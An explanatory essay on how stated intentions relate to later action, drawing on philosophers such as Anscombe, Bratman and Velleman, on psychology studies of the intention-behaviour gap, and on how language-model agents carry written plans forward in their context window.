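# Stated intentions that bind later action in people and language-model agents

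## What does it mean for a stated intention to bind later action?

A stated intention is a statement by a person or program that they will do something. Philosophers have studied how such a statement differs from a prediction. Psychologists have measured how often people do what they said they would, and whether saying it changes what they do. The same questions now arise for language-model agents, because they often write out what they will do before doing it.

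A stated intention binds later action only if stating it changes what the person or agent does afterwards. Suppose a woman tells a canvasser on Monday that she will vote on Thursday, and she does. She may have voted at every election since she was eighteen, so she might have voted without telling anyone. Or suppose a language-model agent, a program in which a language model acts through tools such as a code editor, is asked to repair faulty software. It writes "first reproduce the bug, then patch it" before it touches any file, and then follows that plan. The agent may work in that order on nearly every repair job, with or without a written plan, because programmers usually do and it learned from their text.

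### Predictions, intentions, plans and promises

People use the future tense for several purposes, including predicting and expressing intentions, and the wording rarely shows which. A prediction is an estimate of what will happen, and its justification depends on evidence. An expression of intention tells the hearer what the speaker has decided to do. In *Intention*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1957) distinguished the two by any justification the speaker would give. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with the sentence "I am going to fail this exam". A student has made a prediction if she explains that she has failed every other exam in the course, but she has expressed an intention if she explains that she wants to annoy her parents, which is not, on the face of it, evidence that she will fail. Speaks also considers the reply "Because I always do what I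 want", which sounds like evidence but is evidence only if she already intends to fail. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, someone who says she is going to do something has expressed an intention if the question "Why?", taken as a request for a reason for acting, applies to what she says she will do.

Both opening examples pass this test. If the canvasser asks the woman why, she will probably mention a candidate or a duty rather than her voting record. If a user asks the agent why it will reproduce the bug first, it will probably write that this lets it check the patch. But a model trained on human text readily gives such reasons whatever actually drives its actions, so the test classifies the agent's sentence without showing what produced it.

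Predictions and intentions also fail in different ways. In Anscombe's best-known illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* quotes at length, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Suppose the man buys margarine. If the detective wrote "butter", his record is wrong and he should correct it. If "butter" was on the shopper's own list, he bought the wrong thing, and it would be absurd to change the list instead. Teichman (2022), in *Anscombe and Wittgenstein on Knowledge ‘without Observation’*, discusses another of Anscombe's examples, in which someone says to himself "Now I press Button A" but presses Button B. In Anscombe's words, "the mistake is not one of judgment but of performance".

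That does not cover every unfulfilled intention. The speaker may have lied or since changed her mind. She may also have been wrong about what was possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) sets aside failures that come from a mistaken belief about the means or the possibilities for action. If the polling station closes an hour earlier than the woman thought, she did make an error of judgment.

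In the shopping example, the list's relation to the shopping depends on how the man uses it, not on whether he wrote it himself or his wife gave it to him. An engineer can likewise use an agent's plan as a procedure or as a forecast, without deciding whether a language model has intentions. If the plan is "first reproduce the bug, then patch it" and the agent edits the file at once, an engineer who treats the plan as the procedure for the job will say that the agent performed badly. An engineer who wanted to know in advance what the agent would do will say that the plan was a bad forecast.

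A plan has more structure than a single intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) notes that "plan" can mean either an abstract structure or the state of mind of a person who has adopted one. The abstract structure is perhaps a partial function from circumstances to actions, a rule that supplies an action for some situations and none for the rest. A recipe is a plan in the abstract sense even if nobody ever cooks from it. The agent's line about the bug is also a plan in that sense, but whether the agent has the plan in anything like the psychological sense depends on what it later does with the text.

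A promise gives another person a claim on the speaker. If the woman tells her sister "I promise I'll vote" and then stays at home, the sister is entitled to complain. The woman could drop a mere intention by changing her mind, but only her sister can release her from the promise. A promise therefore creates an obligation even if it has no influence on what she does. Experiments can measure the influence on behaviour, but not the obligation.

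Philosophers disagree about whether a person who intends to do something must also believe that she will do it. Paul Grice observed that "I intend to do A, but I might not do it" sounds odd, which suggests that belief is part of intending. Against this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Bratman's case of someone who intends to mail the bills on the way to work but knows that he is forgetful and does not believe that he will. Defenders of the belief view can reply that he intends only to try, or that forming the intention makes him more confident without making him sure. David Velleman went further and identified intentions with a kind of self-fulfilling expectation, as Holton (2009) explains in *Velleman on Intention*. If cases like Bratman's are possible, and they seem to be common, a person can sincerely state an intention without believing that he will carry it out.

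### Intention as commitment

Intending to vote goes further than wanting to. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman explains the difference by asking why people form intentions for the future when they could simply decide once the moment comes. He answers that people often lack time to deliberate at the moment of action, and that they need to coordinate their actions with other people's and with their own later ones.

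To be useful for this, an intention has to control what a person does. If someone plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, they will normally at least try to take one. A desire doesn't control action in this way, since someone could want a cab all evening without ever looking for one.

An intention also has to resist reconsideration. Bratman argues that people who reopened every decision whenever they learned something new would get little use out of deciding, so leaving a decision alone has to be the default. A person can therefore reasonably act on an earlier intention even if she would have reasonably abandoned it on reconsidering. This is the core of what he means by commitment. He thinks it is misleading to compare a present intention, as Donald Davidson did, to "an interim report", a judgment that lapses if the situation turns out differently. Intentions can still be revoked,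 but it is hard to say when a plan should be reconsidered.

Much of an intention's effect, though, is on other plans. Bratman's example is his intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which means he has to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. He could take the afternoon limousine, but he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out before comparing its price with anything. He can still take a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he weighs speed and convenience against cost only for those two. Bratman uses the term "filter of admissibility" for the way existing plans determine which options he considers.

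The filter works because intentions, unlike desires, have to be consistent with each other and with the person's beliefs. Bratman can rationally want to play basketball today and to finish his paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but he can't rationally intend both. His example of a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand, shows how strict this requirement is. The man knows the machines are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. It is sensible for him to try for each target but would be irrational to intend to hit each, so he must be trying for both without intending to hit both. "I'll try to hit it" is therefore a weaker statement than "I'll hit it", and a speaker may choose it for that reason rather than out of modesty.

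According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman resisted the idea that an intention binds by giving the person one more reason to act. First, a reason can be outweighed by other reasons, whereas someone who intends an end and refuses what she believes to be the only means to it is incoherent however her reasons balance. Second, if deciding created a reason, a foolish decision could tip the balance of reasons in its own favour. His critics answer that the supposed demands for consistency and coherence are a myth, and that there are only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. This debate is about whether people ought to stick to their intentions; whether they do, and whether saying them aloud helps, are empirical questions.

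Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) applied the account to artificial agents. In their design, a major role of the agent's plans is to limit how much further reasoning it must do. The program discards options that conflict with the current plan unless something overrides this default. The engineer builds the commitment in as a rule. A basic language-model agent has no such rule and works from the text of its plan.

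### How a language model carries a plan forward

A language model is a large mathematical function fitted to a huge amount of text. It takes a text as input and outputs a probability for every token, meaning a word or a fragment of a word, that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again on the longer text. After "first reproduce the", the token "bug" might have a probability of 70% and "error" 15%. Whichever token the software draws becomes part of the text that the model uses to compute all later probabilities.

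A language model's context window is the text it takes as input when it produces its next token. The window holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the model has written so far, up to a fixed limit. Before answering or acting, many models write a reasoning trace, a passage of working that the user may never see. The trace is also in the window, so a plan in the trace is part of the input to the next step.

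To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop. A controlling program places the task and descriptions of the available tools in the context window. The model writes some text, possibly including a plan, and ends with a request in a set format, for instance to run the software's tests. The program carries out the request, adds the result below the model's text, and calls the model again. In the repair job, the window after one round contains the bug report, the line "first reproduce the bug, then patch it", the command that ran the tests, and the resulting error message. The model uses all of this to produce its next request, perhaps to open the file named in the error message. The loop stops when the model writes a final answer or the program reaches a limit on steps or cost.

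This basic loop doesn't compare the requests with the plan, though developers can add such a check. Without one, the plan has an effect only as text, by changing the probabilities of the next tokens.

The model also keeps no record of a conversation once it is over. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, call this statelessness, meaning that a model will not recall an earlier commitment unless someone puts the relevant text back into its context window. Products that offer "memory" do this by storing notes and inserting them into the new context window. (Developers could also train the model further on the old text, but that produces a changed model.) Perrier and Bennett argue that language-model agents are not agents in the normal sense, because they are stateless, their tokens are drawn at random, and they are sensitive to small changes of wording. Any persistence they show depends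 on how somebody selects, summarises or appends the earlier text, and an incomplete summary can lose a decision or reverse it.

That argument is based on how the models work, and only experiments can show how often agents lose decisions in practice. Even so, a basic agent differs from a person. Bratman's traveller has his flight in mind whether or not he tells anyone about it, while the agent carries only text from one step to the next, apart from the habits the model learned in training and any changes it has made to the files it works on.

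### Predictive value and binding effect

The predictive value of a stated intention is how much more likely the action is among those who stated it than among those who did not, whatever the reason. Its binding effect is the change in later action caused by stating it. A stated intention can have high predictive value and no binding effect, usually because a common cause produces both the statement and the action. The woman's lifelong habit of voting leads her both to say yes to the canvasser and to go to the polling station. Similarly, the bug report and the model's training may produce both the agent's written plan and its sequence of edits.

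A hypothetical experiment shows how to separate the two quantities. A researcher picks 100 of 200 people at random and asks them whether they will vote. She does not contact the other 100, and later finds out who in each group voted.

| Group (invented figures) | People | Voted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked, said yes | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| Asked, said no | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| All those asked | 100 | 56 | 56% |
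| Not asked | 100 | 52 | 52% |

The answers predict voting well. Among people who said yes, 80% voted, compared with 20% of those who said no, a difference of 60 percentage points. But asking the question raised voting by only 4 points, from 52% to 56%. Because she chose whom to ask at random, the two groups of 100 should contain about the same mix of habitual voters, so habit cannot account for the 4-point difference. If 56 of the people she didn't ask had voted, the answers would have been just as predictive, but asking would have had no effect.

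In a real study of this size, luck could easily account for the difference. Its standard error, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is about 7 points. The researcher would need roughly 2,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true effect of 4 points. The example works if the reader takes the percentages as the true rates in a large population.

Even then, 4 points is the effect of *asking*, and saying "I will" may have a different one. The researcher assigned the question at random, but people chose their own answers, so the figure is an average over those who said yes and those who said no. If *y* is the effect in percentage points on the yes group and *n* the effect on the no group, then

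0.6 × *y* + 0.4 × *n* = 4.

Many pairs of values satisfy this. If being asked made no difference to the people who said no, it added about 6.7 points among those who said yes. If saying no made people 5 points less likely to vote, the effect among those who said yes must have been an increase of 10 points. The yes group could even have stayed the same while the no group became 10 points more likely to vote, perhaps because the question reminded them of the date. The table fits all of these equally well. *y* also combines the effect of hearing the question with the effect of answering it. To separate the two, a researcher would need another group who hear about the election and give no answer.

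A researcher can test whether a language-model agent's stated plan affects its later actions by starting many runs from the same context window, deleting the plan from half of them, and comparing what the agent does. The researcher needs many runs because the agent's tokens are sampled randomly, so two runs can differ even when their starting text is identical. The same test is impossible with a person, because no one can live through the same day twice, once after stating an intention and once without having stated it.

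## How could saying "I will" help to make it true?

Comparing people who stated an intention with people who didn't can show that the statement made a difference, but not how a few words could do that. Most philosophers who have tried to explain it start from the common experience that once someone has said "I will", not acting has a downside it didn't have before. They disagree about what that downside is and about whether saying "I will" is itself a decision.

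### Expectations that fulfil themselves

Velleman (1997), in *How To Share An Intention*, describes a man in an armchair who would like a walk because he enjoys the outdoors and wants the exercise, but not enough to get up. He does want it enough to say "I'm going out for a walk", because talking takes less effort than standing. If he then stays in the chair, he will have said something false, which he would rather avoid. This new motive, added to the ones he already had, may get him out of the chair. Velleman thinks anyone who has struggled with lethargy knows this trick.

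A man who says "I will go for a walk" on his way out of the door was leaving anyway, so his statement predicts the walk but probably has no binding effect. If he says it in his armchair to talk himself into going, it has a binding effect, but it may well be a worse predictor because he is less certain to go.

To explain why the armchair sentence is an intention and not a forecast, Velleman borrows the philosopher John Searle's definition of an intention as a representation that causes an action by representing itself as causing it. On this definition, the man means "I am hereby causing myself to go out for a walk". His walk will happen because he has said so, whereas a walk that was only forecast would happen whether or not anyone mentioned it. He must still be asserting something as true, because otherwise he would have no falsehood to avoid by going.

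A self-fulfilling expectation isn't always an intention. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the case of an insomniac who believes that he won't fall asleep. The belief keeps him awake, and he knows that it does, but nobody would say that he intends to stay awake. Velleman's definition excludes him because it requires the expectation to come from a desire for the thing expected, and the insomniac wants to sleep. The man in the armchair meets this requirement because he says that he will go out of a desire to go.

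Velleman contrasts "I intend" with "I promise", which creates an obligation even if the speaker is lying. If someone says "I intend to take a walk" and the words have no tendency to get him walking, he has only claimed to have an intention. On this account, a sentence counts as an intention only if it has some power to bind. Velleman speaks of a tendency, and admits that the notion is imprecise, because people also forget or revoke real intentions.

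After a person says "I will", he still has his memory of saying it and his idea of how much time he has left to make it true. When Velleman is asked whether he still intends to do something, he sometimes finds only a memory of having said he would and a desire to make it true.

Peter Carruthers draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar mechanism. *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) cites him among the philosophers who hold that people learn their own attitudes by interpreting themselves, with the same skill they use to interpret others. Carruthers argues that silently saying "I'll go to the bank" to oneself is not a decision. A decision is supposed to end deliberation, but the silent sentence leads to action only if the person also believes he has decided and wants to act consistently with his decisions. The sentence therefore only feeds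 into further reasoning that the person is unaware of.

Velleman could accept nearly all of this. His account also requires a further desire, but he calls the sentence an intention because it brings about the action in the way it describes. The two accounts disagree about what to call a decision. In both, "I will" influences action through consistency pressure, the tendency to act in line with what one has already said or done. Both therefore imply that it has little effect on a person who doesn't mind being inconsistent.

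Why people mind having spoken falsely is less clear. Velleman offers the wish not to have done so only as one example of a suitable motive. In later work, summarised in *Conscious Intentions* (Pacherie, 2015), he traces intentions to two more general traits, curiosity and self-awareness. A creature that wants to understand what happens around it, and realises that it is part of what happens, will also want to understand its own behaviour. One way to do that is to act as it already expects to act. Even an unspoken expectation would therefore give it some motive to act on it.

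O'Brien, in *The Subjective Authority of Intention*, doubts that a desire for self-knowledge explains the hold an intention has. A simple, unreflective person can feel bound by her plans without noticing that carrying them out would make her beliefs true. The thought "I must go to the cash machine" also feels like a demand rather than advice to be weighed against the value of self-knowledge. People can feel this demand even on the way to a pub they think they shouldn't be going to.

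O'Brien herself proposes that anyone who forms an intention comes to see herself as open to criticism if she doesn't carry it out. She imagines two women who both plan to read *War and Peace* by the end of the year and watch television instead. One reproaches herself and cancels her streaming subscriptions. The other isn't inclined to reproach herself or do anything about it, and so lacks what O'Brien thinks gives an intention its authority. O'Brien's objection is stronger against the appeal to curiosity than against the armchair example, since even thoughtless people know what it is to have said something that turned out false.

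### Sharing an intention by talking

The armchair example was a step towards a different problem, that of how two people can share one intention. If one friend decides that both of them will go for a walk, she seems to leave the other nothing to decide. But if they announce their walks separately ("I'm going out", "So am I"), each has decided only what she will do herself.

Velleman's solution, which develops an idea of Margaret Gilbert's, is for two friends to exchange conditional statements. The first says "I'll go for a walk if you will". If she meant that she would go only once the other had set off, they might both wait forever. Gilbert takes the condition to be the other's willingness, which the second friend can supply just by answering "Then I will".

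Until the second friend answers, the first can stay at home without having said anything false, because she only said what she would do if her friend were willing. The answer removes that option and also commits the second friend, whose "then" refers to a willingness that the first has already declared. Each must now walk to avoid having said something false, and neither would be in that position without the other's words. Velleman concludes that the two sentences form one statement, in effect "we will", which causes both walks by stating that it will. It belongs to both speakers, like an anecdote that one person starts and another finishes. But each friend has to remember the agreement afterwards and care about it on her own.

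Talking may not be the only way to share an intention. Velleman objected that two people cannot each intend that "we" will act, because each would be deciding for the other. Bratman replied that each can intend it on condition that the other intends it too, and Velleman accepted the reply in a footnote to the same article.

Pacherie puts more emphasis on other people, arguing that conscious intentions are useful largely because they let people coordinate. She also points out how much a person can do without them. In one experiment she describes, participants reached for a target that sometimes moved after they had started. They began to correct their reach more than 300 milliseconds before they signalled that they had noticed the move. Two people working together can't rely on such automatic corrections alone, because neither can directly know what the other is about to do. When the psychologist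 Herbert Clark and his co-workers filmed pairs of people assembling a television stand from a kit, the partners kept making proposals to each other and accepting, altering or rejecting them.

This suggests that a statement can also help make itself true by changing what a partner does. Suppose one partner says "I'll hold this side" and the other goes to fetch the screws. Holding that side is now more useful, and letting go would spoil the other partner's work. This works as long as the partner believes the speaker, even if the speaker has no special dislike of falsehood. Pacherie's larger claim, that conscious intentions may have become established because they helped people cooperate, is speculative, and she herself calls it a "creation myth".

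### Is an intention a belief?

Velleman defines an intention as a kind of expectation, which makes it a kind of belief. Bratman's forgetful man with bills to mail is a problem for this definition. So is his cyclist, who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows that once she is pedalling she may well ride straight past.

Levy (2018), in *Why Cognitivism?*, argues that it doesn't help to say she intends only to *try* to stop. Nothing is blocking the way into the shop, so if she rides past in a daydream she won't have tried to stop either, and any doubt about stopping is equally a doubt about trying. Levy adds Donald Davidson's example of a man who presses hard on a sheet of paper, intending to make ten carbon copies but unsure whether the impression is going through. In Anscombe's example, a man is as certain as he can be that he will break down under torture, yet is determined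 not to. Levy thinks these cases show that the belief view needs good arguments in its favour, though they don't refute it. He finds the arguments for it weak.

Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, sets out three that he and Berislav Marušić have offered:

- When someone asks him whether he will speak at a conference in February, he thinks about the reasons for going and not about the evidence that he will go. The same reasoning seems to give him both an intention and a belief.
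- The sentence "I'm going to be there" expresses both.
- People who intend to go also book hotels, which makes sense only if they believe that they will be there.

If intention and belief were the same thing, all of this would be easy to explain. Schwenkler presents the arguments as inferences to the best explanation, so a better explanation would defeat them.

Levy points out that "I am going to" can express many things besides intention and belief. A five-year-old who says "I am going to be prime minister" is expressing a wish. Hearers normally assume that an adult who announces an intention expects to carry it out, but the speaker can cancel that assumption. "I intend to climb this mountain, but I suspect I might not make it" sounds acceptable, unlike the absurd "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is".

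Planning is the harder case for Levy. Velleman had asked why anyone should plan on his being in Chicago on Tuesday if he has no opinion about whether he will be. Levy replies that other people plan on it because Velleman *told* them he would be there, whatever his state of mind. Levy adds that Velleman needs only to believe he has a reasonable chance of being there to make his own plans, at least if they are tentative. If Levy is right, a speaker with serious doubts should mention them, because people who hear a bare "I'll be there" will assume he has none.

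Clark (2020), in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, agrees with Schwenkler that nobody intends to do something without believing that he will do it, but denies that the intention is the belief. He compares this to a planet, which has to orbit a star although the star is not part of it. One of his arguments is that events can show a belief to be false but not an intention. Someone who intends to sleep in the parlour but ends up in the attic didn't have a false intention, though he had a false belief if he thought he would sleep in the parlour.

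Clark's other argument uses an example from Sarah Paul. Anna decides for excellent reasons to end a love affair, and she believes that she will end it. But her passion for the man and her loathing of her husband are so strong that she will never try. According to Clark, she has the belief without the intention, because the action has never "taken root" in her.

Schwenkler answers both arguments. People do say that the man in the attic was mistaken about where he would sleep, and if he told his host that he would be in the parlour, what he said was false. They don't call the intention itself false, but that may be a quirk of usage, perhaps because intentions aren't supposed to rest on evidence. Schwenkler thinks Anna's belief was exactly as weak as her intention. A sports fan who declares that his team will win but won't bet on it doesn't believe it very strongly. Similarly, Anna doesn't strongly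 believe that she will leave her lover if she buys expensive tickets for a trip with him when the chance comes.

He also gives a counterexample to Clark, who holds that a person who intends to do something must actually be headed towards doing it. Someone sets out for the beach without knowing that the only bridge there has long been closed. She fully intends to go, but it was never true that she was going to get there.

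Schwenkler's reply about Anna is plausible, but it makes confident statements less useful to other people. If strength of belief shows only in what someone does when it matters, Anna's friends can't judge hers from how firmly she says she will leave, and would do better to ask about the tickets. His treatment of doubt has a similar drawback. He holds that intentions often contain unstated conditions, so that "I'll speak at the conference" means "I'll speak unless my child is ill or the airlines shut down". This works well for the conference, but if the cyclist believes only that she will stop at the bookstore unless she forgets, her belief leaves open whether she will forget, which is what she is unsure of.

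Saying "I will" could have a binding effect even if no intention were a belief. The man in the armchair may doubt, as he announces his walk, that he will manage to get up, but the announcement can still move him if he prefers walking to having said something false. Whether intentions are beliefs does matter for Velleman's definition of intention, and for whether a hearer can also learn from "I will" what the speaker expects.

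### The authority to speak for oneself

People normally take one another's word about what they think and intend. Philosophers call this first-person authority, and a traditional explanation is that each person has a better view of her own mind than anyone else has. Richard Moran rejected this explanation in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He argued that a person asked whether she believes that it will rain considers whether it will rain, rather than searching her mind for the belief. Her answer is an avowal, which settles what she thinks instead of reporting a finding. Strijbos and de Bruin quote him as saying of the believer that "it is his business what he thinks about something". Similarly, a person asked whether she will go to a party usually considers whether to go.

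In *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*, McGeer (2008) retells Moran's thought experiment about a woman who perceives her own mental states without error but cannot influence them. She would know no more about herself than a telepath could, and something would still be badly wrong with her. People's ordinary authority over their own minds must therefore involve more than accurate information.

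Making up one's mind may change very little, though. Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a parent who concludes that time with the children matters more than a promotion but keeps working late. Each time the spouse complains, the parent reconsiders and sincerely reaches the same conclusion. Eventually the spouse stops listening. The spouse wants the parent to find out what causes the late evenings and take precautions against it.

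Moran regarded that kind of self-management as a lapse from the ideal. He thought that someone who uses a technique to produce an attitude in himself is passive towards that attitude, even though he applies the technique himself. Strijbos and de Bruin object that Moran treats very different things as the same. Someone who takes drugs when he is low may simply be giving in to a craving, but if he phones a friend because he has good reason to think it will help, he is taking responsibility for his state of mind.

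*Mind-making practices* (McGeer, 2015) bases first-person authority on this sort of self-regulation and compares learning it to learning chess. When a player makes a nonsensical move, his opponent assumes that one of them has made a mistake and needs correcting, rather than trying to work out what private rules he might be following. People treat each other's statements about themselves in much the same way. Hypocrisy makes listeners angry, whereas if they wanted only to predict the speaker, they could simply revise their forecasts. This kind of correction starts in childhood and never quite stops, and through it people learn to make their words and deeds match by adjusting either one.

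On this view, a woman who says "I will" has authority because she can make it true and accepts that others may hold her to it. McGeer calls this "maker's knowledge". One broken resolution doesn't destroy her authority, provided that she responds to the failure in a way others can accept. The theory is therefore more forgiving than one based on accurate self-observation, but it also implies less about behaviour. McGeer's list of acceptable repairs includes apologies, excuses and retractions as well as changes in conduct. Someone who always apologises well for not turning up may therefore keep much of her standing, even though her "I will" doesn't reliably predict what she will do.

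The regulative view also separates knowing what you will do from knowing why you will do it. A man may say that he is giving up sugar for his health when his real motive is vanity. He is wrong about his motive, but he may still be right that he will give up sugar, because that depends on whether he keeps to what he said. Experiments can measure how often people do.

### Invented reasons

People seem to be wrong about their reasons quite often. Strijbos and de Bruin start from a well-known study by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who asked shoppers which of several identical pairs of tights they preferred and why. The shoppers praised the knit, sheerness or elasticity of the pair they had picked, but according to the researchers, its position on the table had actually influenced them. Only one person, a student taking psychology courses, mentioned position. Psychologists call it confabulation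 when people don't know the real explanation and sincerely give an invented one.

If first-person authority depended on observing one's own mind accurately, widespread confabulation would badly undermine it. Strijbos and de Bruin think the regulative view can limit the damage. They imagine a shopper who wrongly credits her choice of tights to the knitting pattern, but who afterwards remembers the pattern, buys only tights that have it, and recommends them to her friends. By acting on her claim to prefer that pattern, she has made the claim a good guide to what she buys. Strijbos and de Bruin say she has earned authority over the preference from then on.

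They go further and suggest that she may have been right about her preference even on the day of the study, only for the wrong reasons. This is harder to accept, because her later purchases would be the same if she had acquired the preference by talking about it, and that simpler description fits the rest of their story. The shopper is also hypothetical, and Nisbett and Wilson did not track what their participants bought later. Choice blindness experiments, in which researchers secretly swap what a person chose, can help to test whether real people live up to reasons they have made up.

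The defence also doesn't cover explanations of past choices. Strijbos and de Bruin say they don't want to judge people's accounts of themselves by later behaviour alone. If someone asks why the shopper picked that pair on that day, "because of the knit" is still the wrong answer, however many similar pairs she goes on to buy. On their view, a person also confabulates if she sincerely claims an attitude but then can't bring her behaviour into line with it, because she wasn't entitled to the claim.

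The defence fails completely where people can't regulate themselves. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe form of amnesia, make up reasons that conflict with their past and that they can't live up to later. They mostly don't realise that anything is wrong, so they don't keep a diary or ask a relative to remind them, as other people with failing memories might. Strijbos and de Bruin also describe Mrs M, a 76-year-old woman whom a stroke had left completely paralysed on her left side. She kept denying the paralysis without hesitation, even after she had plainly failed to lift her left arm.

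## How well do people's stated intentions predict what they do?

Most people can live up to what they say about themselves much better than Mrs M could. Psychologists have measured how often they do, mainly in studies of health. A researcher typically asks people how strongly they agree with a sentence such as "I intend to exercise five times a week", then checks some weeks later what they did. People state these intentions in answer to a questionnaire, so they may be less committed than someone who announces a plan unprompted.

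### From a correlation to a count of people

In 2002 Paschal Sheeran combined ten meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies), which together covered 422 studies and 82,107 people. Intentions explained 28% of the variance in behaviour, according to *Implementation intentions* (Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues, 2015). *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) gives the same result as a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the 28%.

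Suppose a researcher has to guess how often each person in a group exercised. If she knows nothing about them, her best guess for everyone is the group's average, and her average squared error is the variance. Using their stated intentions reduces her average squared error by 28%, but her typical error by only about 15%. Psychologists call a correlation of this size large, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person.

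A correlation also doesn't show whose behaviour is hard to predict. Sheeran therefore looked separately at people who did and didn't intend to act, in studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. These are the median results:

| | Acted | Did not act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to act | 53% | 47% |
| Did not intend to act | 7% | 93% |

Of the people who intended to act, 53% did, compared with 7% of those who didn't intend to. The predictive value of the intention is the difference, 46 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, 54 would have done something other than they intended, and 47 of those would be people who meant to act and didn't. The correlation between intention and action would be 0.50. It would also be 0.50 if 75% of intenders and 25% of non-intenders had acted, but then the mismatches would be split evenly between the groups.

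Part of this imbalance comes from the choice of behaviours studied. Exercise and screening take effort, and anyone who doesn't intend to do them can keep to that intention by doing nothing. With smoking or snacking, people probably fail most often by doing what they said they wouldn't.

Newer figures for exercise are similar. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which 46% of people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, a review of exercise research, quotes a more recent breakdown in which 26% of all participants neither intended to exercise nor did so, and 4.2% exercised without having intended to. The rest had intended to exercise, and about half of them did. So about one in seven of the people who hadn't intended to exercise did so anyway, twice Sheeran's 7%.

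How many people count as failing to act on their intentions also depends on the cutoff researchers choose. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, reanalysed data from almost 1,000 adults who rated their intention to get the recommended amount of physical activity over the next month. They counted people as having acted only if they reported reaching that amount in all four weeks.

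| Intention (1 = strongly disagree, 7 = strongly agree) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active in all four weeks | 0% | 0% | 9% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 51% |

By this strict standard, 65% of intenders failed, including people who managed three weeks out of four. Even among people who agreed as strongly as the scale allowed, barely half did what they intended. The share who followed through rises most between 6 and 7 in the table, so recording only "yes" or "no" loses useful information.

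Conner and Norman also cite later reviews that put the variance explained at 18% to 23%, below Sheeran's 28%. The true figure may be lower, because most studies rely on people to report their own behaviour. Someone who has said she will exercise may later remember exercising more than she did, so consistency pressure can affect her answers as well as her actions. In one review that Conner and Norman describe, intention and perceived control (a person's sense of how much the action is up to her) together explained 26% of the variance in self-reported physical activity, but only 12% of the variance in objectively measured activity.

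### What happens when researchers change the intention

All these figures show how well intentions predict behaviour, and habit or another common cause could explain them. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) therefore collected 47 experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a treatment that succeeded in strengthening their intentions. The treatments changed intentions by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of people in the control group, and did more than about 64% of them.

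These experiments don't measure the binding effect of stating an intention. Researchers had to ask about intentions in both groups to compare them, so both groups stated their intentions and differed in how strong those intentions were.

The effect on behaviour looks small beside the correlational results. Conner and Norman note that reviews of experiments report correlations of 0.08 to 0.18, against 0.40 to 0.48 in reviews of correlational studies. But much of this contrast comes from what the researchers compared. A correlational study includes everyone from people with no intention of acting to people who are determined to act, whereas the treatments shifted the average person by only two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the correlation is 0.53, people who are one standard deviation apart in intention differ on average by 0.53 standard deviations in behaviour. A difference of 0.66 in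 intention should therefore go with a difference in behaviour of

0.66 × 0.53 = 0.35,

which is almost exactly what the experiments found.

This match doesn't prove that the whole correlation is causal, because both figures may overstate the effect of intentions. A treatment that strengthens intentions may also change behaviour by teaching people a skill or making the action seem easier. The correlation includes the influence of whatever made people act in the past. *Effects of Habit and Intention on Behavior* (Hagger, Hamilton and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of this influence from 267 studies. Among people with equally strong habits, those whose intentions were one standard deviation stronger scored 0.317 standard deviations higher on behaviour. The difference fell to 0.215 after also adjusting for past behaviour.

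With 0.215 in place of 0.53, the expected effect of the experiments would be only 0.14. That is probably too low, since questionnaires measure intentions imprecisely, which tends to shrink such estimates. Still, McDermott (2016) identified techniques that raised people's intentions but had no impact on their behaviour, and suggested that larger meta-analyses might be needed.

### When intentions predict better

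An intention can change between the questionnaire and the moment of action. Across seven studies of physical activity that Conner and Norman cite, intention's correlation with behaviour was 0.60 when intentions were stable (36% of the variance) and 0.27 when they weren't (7%). Sheeran and Webb consider stability the best indicator of whether someone will act. They argue that other factors that help people follow through, such as expecting to regret not acting, work by making intentions more stable. *What Predicts the Physical Activity Intention-Behavior Gap?* (Rhodes, Cox and Sayar, 2022) reports that commitment, few conflicting goals and seeing exercise as part of one's identity were also associated with a closer match between intention and action.

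However, people with steady intentions may also have steady routines, so making someone's intention more stable might not change what she does. A researcher also has to ask at least twice to find out whether an intention is stable, however confident the first answer is.

Jekauc and colleagues think researchers have paid too little attention to how a person's intentions change over time. In one study they cite, 71% of the variance in daily intentions to be active came from day-to-day differences within the same person. Most research compares people with each other, so it can't show whether a woman exercises more in the weeks when she intends to more strongly. She might go to the gym out of habit in a week when she hardly cares, or be keen to go but have to work late.

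Jekauc and colleagues also criticise vague questions. A researcher may ask whether people intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, then measure their minutes of activity in a single week. Someone who exercises regularly for those six months could be ill that week. Jekauc and colleagues would instead ask people on each weekday whether they intend to go to that Friday's fitness class, then record who comes. Matching the question to the action removes a source of error, but it doesn't make people more reliable. A specific intention is in one way easier to break, because someone who intended to go on Friday but goes on Saturday has broken that intention, even though they still exercised that week.

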